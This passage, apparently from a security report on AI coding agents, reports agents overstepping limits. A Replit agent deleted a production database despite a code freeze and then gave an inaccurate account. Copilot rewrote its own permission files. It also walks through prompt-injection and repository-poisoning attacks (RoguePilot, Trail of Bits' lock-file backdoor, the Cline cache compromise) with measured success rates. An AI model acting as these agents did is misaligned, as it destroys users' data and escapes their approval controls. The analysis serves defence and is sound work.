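The record also lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in Visual Studio Code, a separate program. A company that checked its software against the record alone could have concluded that its Visual Studio Code users had nothing to update.

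### An agent must not be able to change its own permissions

An approval step protects the developer only if the agent cannot remove it. This rule was easy to break because the permissions file looked like any other project file. Rehberger had described a similar flaw in Amp, another coding agent, a few days earlier.

The rule has to cover more than one file. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he pointed to other files the agent could write that also led to code execution. GitHub's researcher found another, which controlled how the editor starts an MCP server. When he asked the agent about an issue he had prepared, the agent changed this file, and the editor launched a program he had chosen before he could review the change. Developers often use several agents on one project, and Rehberger points out that one agent could loosen another's permissions.

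By late August 2025, GitHub had stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. The test edition of the editor also asked for confirmation before the agent changed sensitive files inside that folder. Microsoft's current guidance, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, warns that this confirmation applies to supported edits and may not stop a command or another tool from changing the same files. Automatic approval can also bypass it. A stronger design would store the permissions where neither the agent nor the commands it runs can change them.

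GitHub's researcher also found two ways to leak the developer's GitHub token without changing any settings. In both, he asked Copilot about an issue, and the agent read the token from a local file and sent it to an outside server without asking for approval. An editor with its standard tools and GitHub's MCP server met all three of Willison's conditions. The editor now asks before it contacts a new address. A tool's output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but the researcher could still trick it reliably.

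### Issues, setup instructions and plugins as entry points

None of these attacks requires prior access to the developer's computer. The attacker only needs to get text or code into the material the developer asks the agent to work on, and software projects take in such material all day.

In RoguePilot, the material was a GitHub issue. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the flaw in GitHub Codespaces, and The Hacker News reported it in February 2026. Codespaces gives a developer a ready-made editor and working environment on a remote machine, which she can open directly from an issue. When she did, Codespaces passed the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt, without waiting for her to ask anything. A stranger who wrote the login report would therefore, in effect, have written Copilot's first prompt.

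Although the agent was supposed to be restricted to the project folder, Orca's researcher used this to make Copilot read a token stored elsewhere in the environment and leak it through a file that the editor processed automatically. According to SecurityWeek, the token gave read and write access to the repository, so an outsider who had posted an issue could take over the repository. GitHub fixed the flaw after Orca reported it.

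GitHub's August 2025 post had recommended Codespaces as a sandbox for agent mode. Codespaces still keeps the agent away from the developer's laptop, and RoguePilot did not change that, but the sandbox contained a valuable credential. Orca recommends that vendors stop passing issue text to an agent automatically and give tokens narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes.

Mozilla's security research programme, 0DIN, showed that an attack can also start with a project's installation instructions. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent followed the setup notes, hit an ordinary error and ran the fix the error message recommended. That fix fetched and ran a command from outside the repository, which gave the attacker a connection to the machine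 with the developer's full privileges.

A human reviewer or a scanner would have found no malicious code in the repository, because the harmful code arrived only during setup. By following a stranger's documentation, the agent ended up executing a stranger's code. People do the same when they paste installation commands from a web page, but an agent does it faster and treats an error as another step to complete. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful demonstration and give no success rate, model version or permission setting, so their account shows only that the attack is possible.

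Add-ons give attackers further entry points. A rules file gives an agent standing instructions for a project, and a plugin can bring its own commands, scripts and connections to outside services. Red Hat (2026) notes that Claude Code plugins run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions, and that the user approves the installation once, not each part. Marketplaces try to limit the risk by tying each plugin to a reviewed version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that researchers at Air Security found a way around this in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the reviewed version but did not check that they had received it, so whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code. By 21 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw and Microsoft had not. Google does not plan to fix it because it is retiring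 the Gemini CLI.

### How often poisoned repositories succeed

Two studies from 2026 measured how often such attacks work. Both used a method known as repository poisoning, planting harmful code in real open-source projects and then giving agents routine tasks. This method overlaps with prompt injection, but planted code can also do damage without influencing the model, because the agent runs it during the task.

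*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 20 projects in four programming languages. The planted code tried to send a dummy secret to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The researchers varied the task, the wording of the request and the agent's standing instructions across 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4.

The task made the largest difference. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the project's tests, 24.9% when asked to install and build the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature, and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. The agent usually opened the planted file in both of the first two tasks, but it tended to examine the file as a possible problem during installation and treat it as a tool to use during testing. In an unfamiliar project, a request to run the tests was about five times as likely to end in a leak as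 a request to fix a bug, though it may sound safer to our developer.

Instructing the agent not to run unverified code made it warn the user more often, but did not clearly lower the attack's success rate. The warning often came after the code had run. Very terse requests reduced the success rate somewhat, apparently because the agent did less work. In one project, it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the planted code.

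The researchers also ran smaller comparisons with Codex on GPT-5.5, the open-source agent OpenCode on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running tests was the riskiest task in every combination of agent and model, and Claude Code was the most resistant. All of these agents could take any action without asking for approval. The rates therefore apply to developers who have turned approvals off, and the study does not show how much approvals would have helped.

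*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more persistent attacker. Its system tailored the planted code to the project, the task and the agent, and tried again when an attempt failed. Starting from 136 clean projects, the researchers tested four agents against four kinds of harm: data theft, file destruction, backdoors (hidden ways back into the software) and the replacement of security-sensitive values. The system needed about eight attempts per project for data theft and file destruction, and about five for a backdoor.

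| Agent and model | Data theft | File destruction | Tampering | Backdoor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |

These rates are far higher than those of Zhu and colleagues, largely because a project counts as a success if any attempt worked. This fairly models a determined attacker, who can test attacks on a private copy of the agent before publishing anything, but the rates in the table don't measure the chance that a random malicious repository defeats Claude Code.

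The team then replayed the 384 successful repositories on other combinations of agent and model, which better shows how a model handles an attack prepared for a different combination. Replacing the model inside the same agent changed the attacks' average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while moving the same model to another agent changed it by 9.1 points at most. With Opus 4.8, attacks made for other agents succeeded 28% to 29% of the time, whichever agent ran it. The rate was slightly lower, at 25.5%, for the newer Opus 5 in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the model for its safety before they choose the agent for its features.

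Both studies assume that the attacker can put code into the repository. The attacker needs a merged pull request or a stolen account to do this in the web shop's own repository, but needs no such access if the developer downloads a library or sample project that the attacker published.

### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

If the model is fooled, the developer is supposed to catch the result when asked for approval. The most detailed published figures on these approvals come from Anthropic, whose engineers reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The company's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, put the rate at 97%.

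Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is whether they stop the dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's account of an Anthropic experiment, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

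The same account says that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work. People apparently do read a plan, which is short, comes once and describes what will happen to their project. They have much less to think about when the agent asks for the twentieth time to run a command. Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it used them to argue for its own replacement for prompts. But the pattern fits the survey of inline completion users, in which fewer than a third said they always review suggestions thoroughly.

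Even a careful developer could have approved the setup command in Mozilla's demonstration, because it looked normal and its harmful part arrived only once it ran. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a command will execute, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Microsoft's guidance sensibly tells developers to check the actual command, path and address rather than the agent's explanation of them, though this takes the most effort at the point when people are least patient.

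### Automatic approval and local sandboxes

Auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that checks each action and interrupts the user only for those it classifies as risky. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, while Enterprise customers still have to turn it on. In the experiment that Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and let 116 through. Its performance did not decline over a session, and on these figures it is much better than a tired person. Willison's objection to filters still applies, because an attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it passes.

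Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs. Willison reports that none of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. He would love to believe that the problem is solved, but he has publicly predicted a coding agent security disaster for 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that material in a codebase could mislead agents with automatic approval into running harmful code.

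The result of zero in 720 and the 25.5% that Yang and colleagues measured for Opus 5 in Claude Code come from tests of different kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs used injected instructions, which a model can learn to ignore. Yang and colleagues hid harmful code in places that a legitimate task would execute, so a model could ignore every instruction in the project and still run that code. Good results on prompt injection therefore don't establish that an agent can safely run a stranger's project.

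A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, whether or not anyone has judged the command safe. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025. The user sets which folders and network addresses commands may reach, and the agent can work within those limits without asking (InfoQ, 2025). In Anthropic's internal testing, this reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial summary of the company's post. The remaining prompts are for attempts to go beyond the limits, so they are more likely to deserve attention.

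A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its built-in sandbox restricts terminal commands, while file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) still run directly on the developer's machine. A similar sandbox in Copilot would not have prevented the file edit central to CVE-2025-53773, but it could have limited the commands that followed, as long as the agent could not also edit the sandbox's settings. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine covers the other tools as well.

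Network limits matter as much as file limits. An agent that can read the shop's code and contact any server can leak the code even from inside a sandbox, and according to Microsoft's guidance, the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing connections by default. If the sandbox lets the agent write to the project, the agent can also leave bad code there for the developer to merge. The developer therefore still has to decide which credentials and connections a task needs. To fix the login bug, the agent needs the shop's code and a test database with invented customers, but not her cloud key or access to the company's private repositories.

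### The Replit database deletion

An agent with too much access can also cause damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent from Replit, a browser-based service for writing and hosting software. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, even though he had declared a code freeze and told it not to make changes without his permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

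Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. Lemkin tried the restore function despite the agent's message that the data could not be restored, and it worked. The agent also produced a confession, which news reports quoted widely, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model generates an explanation of its error the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

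Replit's agent worked on the company's servers rather than on Lemkin's computer, but the weakness is the same as in a local editor. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Microsoft writes in its guidance that instructions "aren't an enforcement boundary". A person with the same credentials could also have ignored the instruction and deleted the database, which is why many companies don't give developers routine write access to live data.

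Masad said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. The agent can still misread a request and delete everything it can reach, but with separate databases it will delete test data.

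## A coding agent assigned to an issue: GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Replit responded to the deleted database by limiting what its agent could reach, and GitHub designed Copilot cloud agent similarly. The agent runs commands on a temporary machine without asking for approval. GitHub limits which code it can change, which credentials it holds, and what can happen to its work before a person reviews it. But in August 2025, *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that an outsider could use the agent to insert a backdoor into a project while most of these limits worked as intended.

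### What the agent can reach while it works

Suppose a stranger reports the login bug on the web shop's public repository, and the developer assigns the issue to Copilot. According to GitHub's documentation of the agent's risks, only people with write access, like her, can start the agent, and comments from anyone else never reach it. If anyone could start the agent, a stranger could post an issue and set the shop's agent to work on it before anybody at the shop noticed. GitHub tightened the rule for pull requests in August 2025. Since then, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent responds to a comment only if someone with write access mentions it by name. Others can still comment on the agent's code, but the developer decides which suggestions it acts on.

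The agent works in a temporary environment, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes per session. The agent can change only the repository the developer chose and, by default, can read only that one. Unlike the pull request in CamoLeak, a stranger's bug report about the shop can't normally lead the agent to the company's payment code, though an administrator can give the agent wider access.

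Administrators can use content exclusions to make Copilot ignore certain files, but the cloud agent does not follow this setting. It can read and change the excluded files in the repository it is working in.

The agent can push to only one branch. For the login bug, GitHub creates a new branch, unless the developer asked for changes to an existing pull request, in which case the agent uses that pull request's branch. It cannot push to the main version, so neither a misunderstanding nor an injected instruction can directly change the code that customers use. Its credentials allow only simple pushes, and it cannot directly run Git, the program that manages the repository's history.

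The shop's workflows need secrets, such as the key that deploys new code to the live site. According to GitHub's application card for its agents, Copilot does not receive these secrets, only those an administrator has added specifically for it. The credentials it does hold still need protection because researchers got the agent to expose four of them in 2026, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

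A firewall restricts the agent's internet access, mainly to prevent leaks. By default the agent can reach GitHub and the public sites where programmers download packages and other software, which it needs to build the shop. If it tries another address, the firewall blocks the request, and a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning can help a reviewer notice suspicious behavior, since an agent fixing a password check has little reason to contact an unknown server.

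GitHub acknowledges several gaps in the firewall. It covers only programs that the agent starts through its terminal tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that a project defines for the agent. A sophisticated attack may also bypass it.

GitHub also filters hidden characters out of issues and comments before the agent receives them. This is meant to stop a stranger from giving the agent instructions that the developer can't see.

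### Automatic checks on the agent's code

Before it asks for a review, the agent runs the project's tests and linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. Since October 2025, it has also checked its code with GitHub's security tools, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*. CodeQL scans the new code. Another tool looks up any new dependency (a component written by someone else) in the GitHub Advisory Database, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys in the code. Copilot code review then checks the whole change.

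These tools catch some mistakes more reliably than others. If the agent fixed the login bug with a query that was open to SQL injection, CodeQL would have a good chance of finding the flaw, as it did in Pearce's experiment. A fix that accidentally let customers into each other's accounts might not match any known pattern, so the tools could miss it.

When a tool finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing, but GitHub does not guarantee a fix. A project that wants unresolved findings to block a merge has to set this up itself. In its guide for enterprises, GitHub suggests a branch rule that requires code scanning results.

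In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other vendors' agents that work on its platform, including Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* lists CodeQL, the dependency check and secret scanning, but not Copilot code review. These agents follow the project's Copilot settings, so an administrator who turns CodeQL off for Copilot also turns it off for Claude.

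GitHub claimed in the same announcement that the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October. That is not many for a service of GitHub's size. Nobody outside GitHub can tell how well the checks work without knowing how many pull requests they examined and how many problems they missed.

### From draft pull request to merge

The agent delivers the login fix as a draft pull request. It cannot mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so its code reaches the main version only when someone else takes those steps. GitHub's documentation describes this as required human review, but the software cannot make that person read the code before merging it.

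When a pull request requires approval, GitHub does not count approval from the developer who assigned the issue to Copilot. Copilot is formally the author of the login fix, so an ordinary approval requirement would let her approve it herself. She, or a thief who had taken over her account, could then ask Copilot for any change and approve it without anyone else's review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve the pull request.

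GitHub already had this rule in July 2025, while the agent was in preview. The rule matters only in projects that require approvals. A volunteer who maintains a small project alone can assign an issue to Copilot and merge the result without anyone else seeing it.

The project's workflows also don't run on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button to start them. Workflows run the code in the pull request, often with access to tokens and secrets that the agent never had, so an agent under a stranger's influence could write code that steals them when it runs. GitHub therefore treats Copilot's pull requests like those from an outside contributor to an open-source project. It advises the person starting the workflows to inspect the changes first, especially any to the files that define the workflows.

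GitHub also keeps records that help reconstruct what happened. Each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) names Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, and the commit message links to the session log. Since April 2026, the agent has also signed its commits. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the signature shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the code is safe or that the agent's instructions were legitimate.

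### The Trail of Bits demonstration

Trail of Bits built a small web application for choosing a security vendor and put it in a public repository. Playing the attacker, the firm posted an issue that asked for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained instructions that a maintainer (someone who runs the project) would not see when viewing it on GitHub. Playing the maintainer, the firm assigned the issue to Copilot. The agent added the two languages and opened a pull request that looked normal.

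The request for translations gave the agent a good reason to add a dependency, and therefore to change the project's lock file. A lock file records the exact version of each dependency and where to download it. Software generates the file, and it can be very long. According to Trail of Bits, programmers rarely review changes to lock files, and even more rarely check each address in them.

In Copilot's pull request, one of those addresses led to the attacker's altered copy of a legitimate component. Once the maintainer merged the change and deployed the application, the attacker could run commands on the server by sending it a web request. The firm confirmed this on a test copy of the application.

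As in CamoLeak, the model failed to distinguish a stranger's text from its user's request. The damage lasts longer here because the backdoor stays in the application until somebody finds it.

This is one demonstration on a project the firm wrote for the purpose, and Trail of Bits gives no success rate. It does show how each of GitHub's limits bears on a complete attack:

| Limit | Effect in the demonstration |
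|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Held, but a maintainer started it on the attacker's text |
| One repository, one branch | Held, but the merge carried the backdoor into the main version |
| Restricted credentials | The attack did not need to steal any |
| Filter for hidden text | Removed some kinds of hidden text but not the kind in the issue |
| Firewall | Did not help, because the attacker's material was on a permitted site |
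| Merge by a person | Held, but the maintainer had to notice one address in the lock file |
| Requester's approval does not count | Relevant only if the project requires approvals |
| Workflows wait for a person | Irrelevant, because the backdoor worked after deployment |

The firewall failed for much the same reason as GitHub's image relay did in CamoLeak. Both treated a known site as safe even though strangers could use it for their own purposes. GitHub also built the firewall mainly to stop data from leaving, while this attack only had to bring something in.

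The rule that the requester cannot approve the pull request would have brought in a second reviewer. That reviewer would have seen the same address in the lock file, so the rule would have helped only if they checked that file.

### Why the maintainer's permission does not cover the issue's author

When the developer assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub checks that she has write access but not who wrote the issue. She assigns it based on her own understanding of the task, perhaps after a quick look at a polite request for translations, but the agent works from the full text of the issue.

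GitHub withholds outsiders' comments from the agent, but gives it the body of an issue written by an outsider once somebody assigns the issue to it. Passing on the issue is practical because many bug reports on a public project come from outsiders, and an agent that could not read them would be much less useful. It also lets the person with the least authority over the project write most of the agent's instructions.

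A developer could instead write a new issue in her own words and assign that one to the agent. This would remove most of the risk, and it fits GitHub's advice to give the agent clear, well-defined tasks. Some risk would remain because the agent can also look up other issues in the repository while it works, and strangers may have written those too.

The same gap exists in Microsoft Teams, where a developer can start the agent from a conversation. Only participants with write access can have it make changes. But according to GitHub's instructions for the integration, contributors without write access can add to the conversation, and the agent uses what they write as context. A company's chat is less exposed than a public issue page, but it can include people who aren't trusted with the code.

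David C's rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. The cloud agent follows this rule fairly well. Both the agent and a stranger can propose a change to a public project, but neither can merge it, and neither can normally start the project's workflows alone.

The attack mainly hides the attacker's role in the change. If a stranger had submitted the altered lock file directly, the maintainer would have seen an unknown name and might have checked it more carefully. But the change came from Copilot, at the maintainer's own request. Under GitHub's current rules, the commits would also carry a "Verified" mark and name the maintainer as co-author. These records correctly show who wrote the code and who started the task, but a reviewer would have to go back to the issue to see whose idea the change was.

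### Whether the newer checks would catch the backdoor

GitHub introduced the automatic security checks two months after the demonstration, and they would probably not have stopped it. CodeQL examines the project's own code, but the backdoor was in a component that the project downloads. The Advisory Database lists problems that people have already reported, so it would not include a component altered for a single attack. Secret scanning would have had no password or key to find.

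Copilot code review has the best chance of catching the attack, because a model can read all of a long lock file that a person might skim, and it might notice an odd address. Automatic reviews of the cloud agent's pull requests used to be limited, but GitHub (2026) has since announced, in August, that they could now be full reviews. Trail of Bits has not reported repeating its test against these checks. The reviewing model also receives the pull request's title and description, which the coding agent wrote after reading the attacker's text, so the review is not fully independent.

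GitHub's current documentation describes the filter for hidden text in general terms and gives one example of what it removes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the filter now catches the kind of hidden text that Trail of Bits used. Even a perfect filter would leave the visible text, and a long bug report full of error messages gives an attacker plenty of room to hide instructions.

### Settings that loosen the limits

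Most of the limits described so far are defaults, and a repository's administrators can change several of them. The most consequential change became possible in March 2026, when GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes code. GitHub added the setting to save time, since the project's full tests otherwise don't run until someone approves them.

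With this setting on, code that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's issue can run before anyone has seen it, with whatever access the workflow has. GitHub warns that the unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The agent's restrictions matter much less, because code on its one permitted branch can use a workflow to do things the agent could not do itself. The setting may be reasonable for a private repository where only employees write issues and the workflows hold no valuable secrets, but it is a poor choice for the web shop, where anyone can report a bug and a workflow deploys the live site.

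GitHub's guide for enterprises, which now calls the product "Copilot in the cloud", still describes waiting for approval as the default. The guide says repository administrators can turn the requirement off, and advises enterprise owners to talk to them beforehand. This suggests that owners cannot enforce the requirement centrally, so a company may need to check the setting in each repository.

Administrators have been able to allow more addresses through the firewall or turn it off since the agent's preview, according to GitHub's announcement at the time. They can also make it stricter by removing the recommended list of software sites, though the agent may then be unable to install what it needs. The automatic checks became optional in March 2026. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives the example of turning off CodeQL for a project on which it takes a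 long time.

Other ordinary setup changes also increase exposure. An injected instruction could cause the agent to misuse any secret that an administrator adds for it. Each MCP server adds tools and data that the firewall does not cover. Branch rules that the agent cannot comply with normally block it from working on a project at all. An administrator can exempt Copilot from those rules, but doing so may remove a protection. Until April 2026, a rule requiring signed commits was one of the rules that blocked the agent.

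Letting Copilot approve pull requests could weaken the rule about requesters. Administrators can restrict its approvals to certain files, and new commits cancel any approval it has given. The shop could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to the login code. GitHub does not say whether Copilot may approve pull requests that the cloud agent wrote. If it may, then in a project that requires one approval, the requester could be the only person who looks at the agent's code before it is merged. In its application card, GitHub advises customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them.

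Some newer settings tighten the limits. GitHub (2026) lets administrators require one more approval than usual for tasks that start in Microsoft Teams. GitHub (2026) has also extended its central enterprise settings to the cloud agent, including control over which plugins it may use. An enterprise can also name a team that must approve any edit to the files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. This addresses the weakness behind CVE-2025-53773, in which the agent could rewrite its own permissions. The cloud agent can still propose such an edit, but the edit cannot take effect on the main version until that team approves it.

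Copilot automations run without anyone assigning them an issue. By default, they ignore events from users without write access. An administrator who changes that default gives up the limited protection that the maintainer provided in the Trail of Bits scenario.

### Compared with agent mode

For a task that involves a stranger's text, the cloud agent is much safer than Copilot in the editor. An attacker who took over Copilot in the editor could get the developer's whole computer, while one who takes over the cloud agent gets a machine that holds one repository and a few chosen secrets, has limited internet access, and lasts no more than about an hour.

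The improvement depends on where the agent runs. By default it runs on GitHub's machines, but a company can use its own machines instead, for instance when the project needs a server on the company's private network. An injected instruction may then reach that network too. GitHub recommends using its machines or, failing that, company machines that are discarded after one job.

The developer can also put her laptop back at risk when she reviews the agent's work. To try the login fix before approving it, she might download the agent's branch and run the shop. In the Trail of Bits scenario, this would have installed the attacker's component on her computer. Testing the branch in a separate environment avoids this.

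A person also now reviews the finished change instead of each command. The changed lines show what the agent left in the project, but not everything it did while working. If it had sent the shop's code to an outsider, the pull request could still look perfect. Someone who opened the session log might discover the leak, but only after it had happened.

Agent mode might have given the maintainer in the demonstration one more chance to stop the attack, because the editor would normally have asked her to approve the command behind the altered lock file. But Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten such requests, so she could easily have approved this one too. Since March 2026, a developer can also ask the cloud agent for a plan and approve it before the agent writes any code, according to GitHub's announcement of the feature. A plan helps her catch a misunderstanding of the login bug,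 but it is less reliable against an attack because the same model writes it after reading the same issue.

The difference between the two levels also depends on how a developer uses agent mode. If she turns on automatic approval, she no longer checks each command, and she gets none of the cloud agent's limits. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a partial remedy, a local sandbox that restricts the files and network addresses Copilot's terminal commands can reach (GitHub, 2026). She has to turn it on herself, and it does not add a second reviewer. Code that agent mode writes becomes part of her pull request, under her name, and the pull request need not show that an agent was involved.

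## Agents that an outsider can start: the Cline compromise and tests of other vendors' tools

Copilot cloud agent doesn't act on a stranger's issue until someone with write access assigns the issue to it. Many projects skip this check for routine chores. A popular project can receive more issues than its maintainers have time to read. An event-triggered agent can label each new issue, ask for missing details or draft a reply without a maintainer having to start it. On the web shop's repository, the login report could get a label and a reply while the developer was asleep. But anyone who can post an issue can then also start the agent, as often as they like.

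Such an agent usually runs in a GitHub Actions workflow that the project sets up using a ready-made component (an "action") from a vendor such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The project's maintainers decide who can start the agent, which tools it can use and which credentials its job can access. The maintainers of Cline, a widely used coding assistant, gave their agent a token with few permissions but let anyone start the agent and allowed it to run commands. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's software.

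### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as an editor extension or as a command-line program, which they download from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The company has announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue to give its author a first response. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a flaw in the workflow within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026).

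Anthropic's action normally does not run for people without write access. Cline turned this restriction off, since most bug reports come from outsiders, and allowed the agent to run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The workflow also copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. Claude's ability to distinguish a title from an instruction was therefore the only safeguard against an anonymous user running commands on the runner.

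Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic API key. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instruction in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The model fetched code from outside the project, and that code ran before the model could inspect it.

According to its own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline had limited the agent's token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so the token could not change any code. The runner was temporary, and the only other secret in the job was the key for Anthropic's service. With these limits, the worst a stranger should have been able to do was steal that key and post nonsense in the issues.

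### How the agent's job led to the publishing credentials

Workflows often cache the components they download so that later jobs do not have to fetch them again. On GitHub Actions, all jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache. Any of these jobs can write to it, even if its workflow never uses caching and its token is read-only.

Another Cline workflow published a test version of the software every night. It ran components from the shared cache in a job that held the publishing credentials. An attacker who could run code in the issue-sorting job could therefore leave altered components in the cache for the nightly job to run. GitHub does not allow a job to overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue-sorting job had no permission to delete one. Khan had a way around both limits, and a change to GitHub's cache policy in November 2025 had made it much faster.

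Restricting the token could not contain the damage because a token's permissions limit only what its holder can ask GitHub to do, not what code on the runner can leave behind for another job. The trust boundary failed between a job that read strangers' text and a job that held the credentials for Cline's releases.

Cline's separate process for full releases should also have protected its users. That workflow did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve those releases. But the nightly credentials could publish full releases too, so anyone who had them could skip the approval step by publishing directly. On the two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension, a token covers all of a publisher's extensions, so the token for the test extension also worked for the real one. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and full versions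 of its command-line program under the same package name.

The web shop could easily make the same mistakes. Suppose its issue-sorting agent has a read-only token, and a nightly job deploys a test copy of the site. If the agent and that job share a cache, and the key for the test server also works on the live one, a stranger who posts a bug report may be able to get access to customer records.

### From an unanswered report to an unauthorised release

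Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and sent a last email on 7 February, for which he received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began to replace its credentials.

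Cline replaced the two marketplace tokens successfully, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, the company checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working npm and marketplace credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

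At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as obsolete a few minutes later, and revoked the right token. The unauthorised version was live for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

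The attacker's only change to the package, apart from its version number, was to make it also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Rizwan calls this harmless. Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, considers it a security risk because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer and connects to messaging services. Her view is more convincing because the people affected had not chosen to run such a program. The harm could still have been worse, since the same token would have let the attacker install software that stole credentials from their machines.

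Cline compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. The compromise did not affect the editor extension, which has millions of installs.

### What remains unconfirmed about the attack

Cline has confirmed that any GitHub user could exploit the issue-sorting workflow and that an unauthorised party used a stolen npm token. Nobody has publicly established how that party got the token.

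Some evidence suggests that the attack went through the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything, Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly workflow. They matched the traces left by Cacheract, an open-source tool for cache attacks that he had released himself. He concludes that someone appears to have tampered with the cache, but says it is unclear whether they got in through the issue-sorting agent, which he calls the most obvious path. He also only presumes that the person who published the package in February exploited the flaw.

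Other accounts differ in how certain they are about the attacker's route. Gooding calls the cache attack "suspected", while trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* treats the link from the compromised workflow to the stolen token as a fact. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the flaw but does not identify an issue or account that did so. The issue-sorting agent is the most likely way in, and even if the attacker used another, the case is strong evidence that the configuration was dangerous. Either way, Cline could have prevented the release by deleting the right token on 9 February.

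### PromptPwnd and the settings that let outsiders in

Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, had found the same kind of configuration in other projects and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow as vulnerable if it puts outsiders' text in an agent's prompt and gives the agent both a powerful credential and tools that can run commands or change issues and pull requests.

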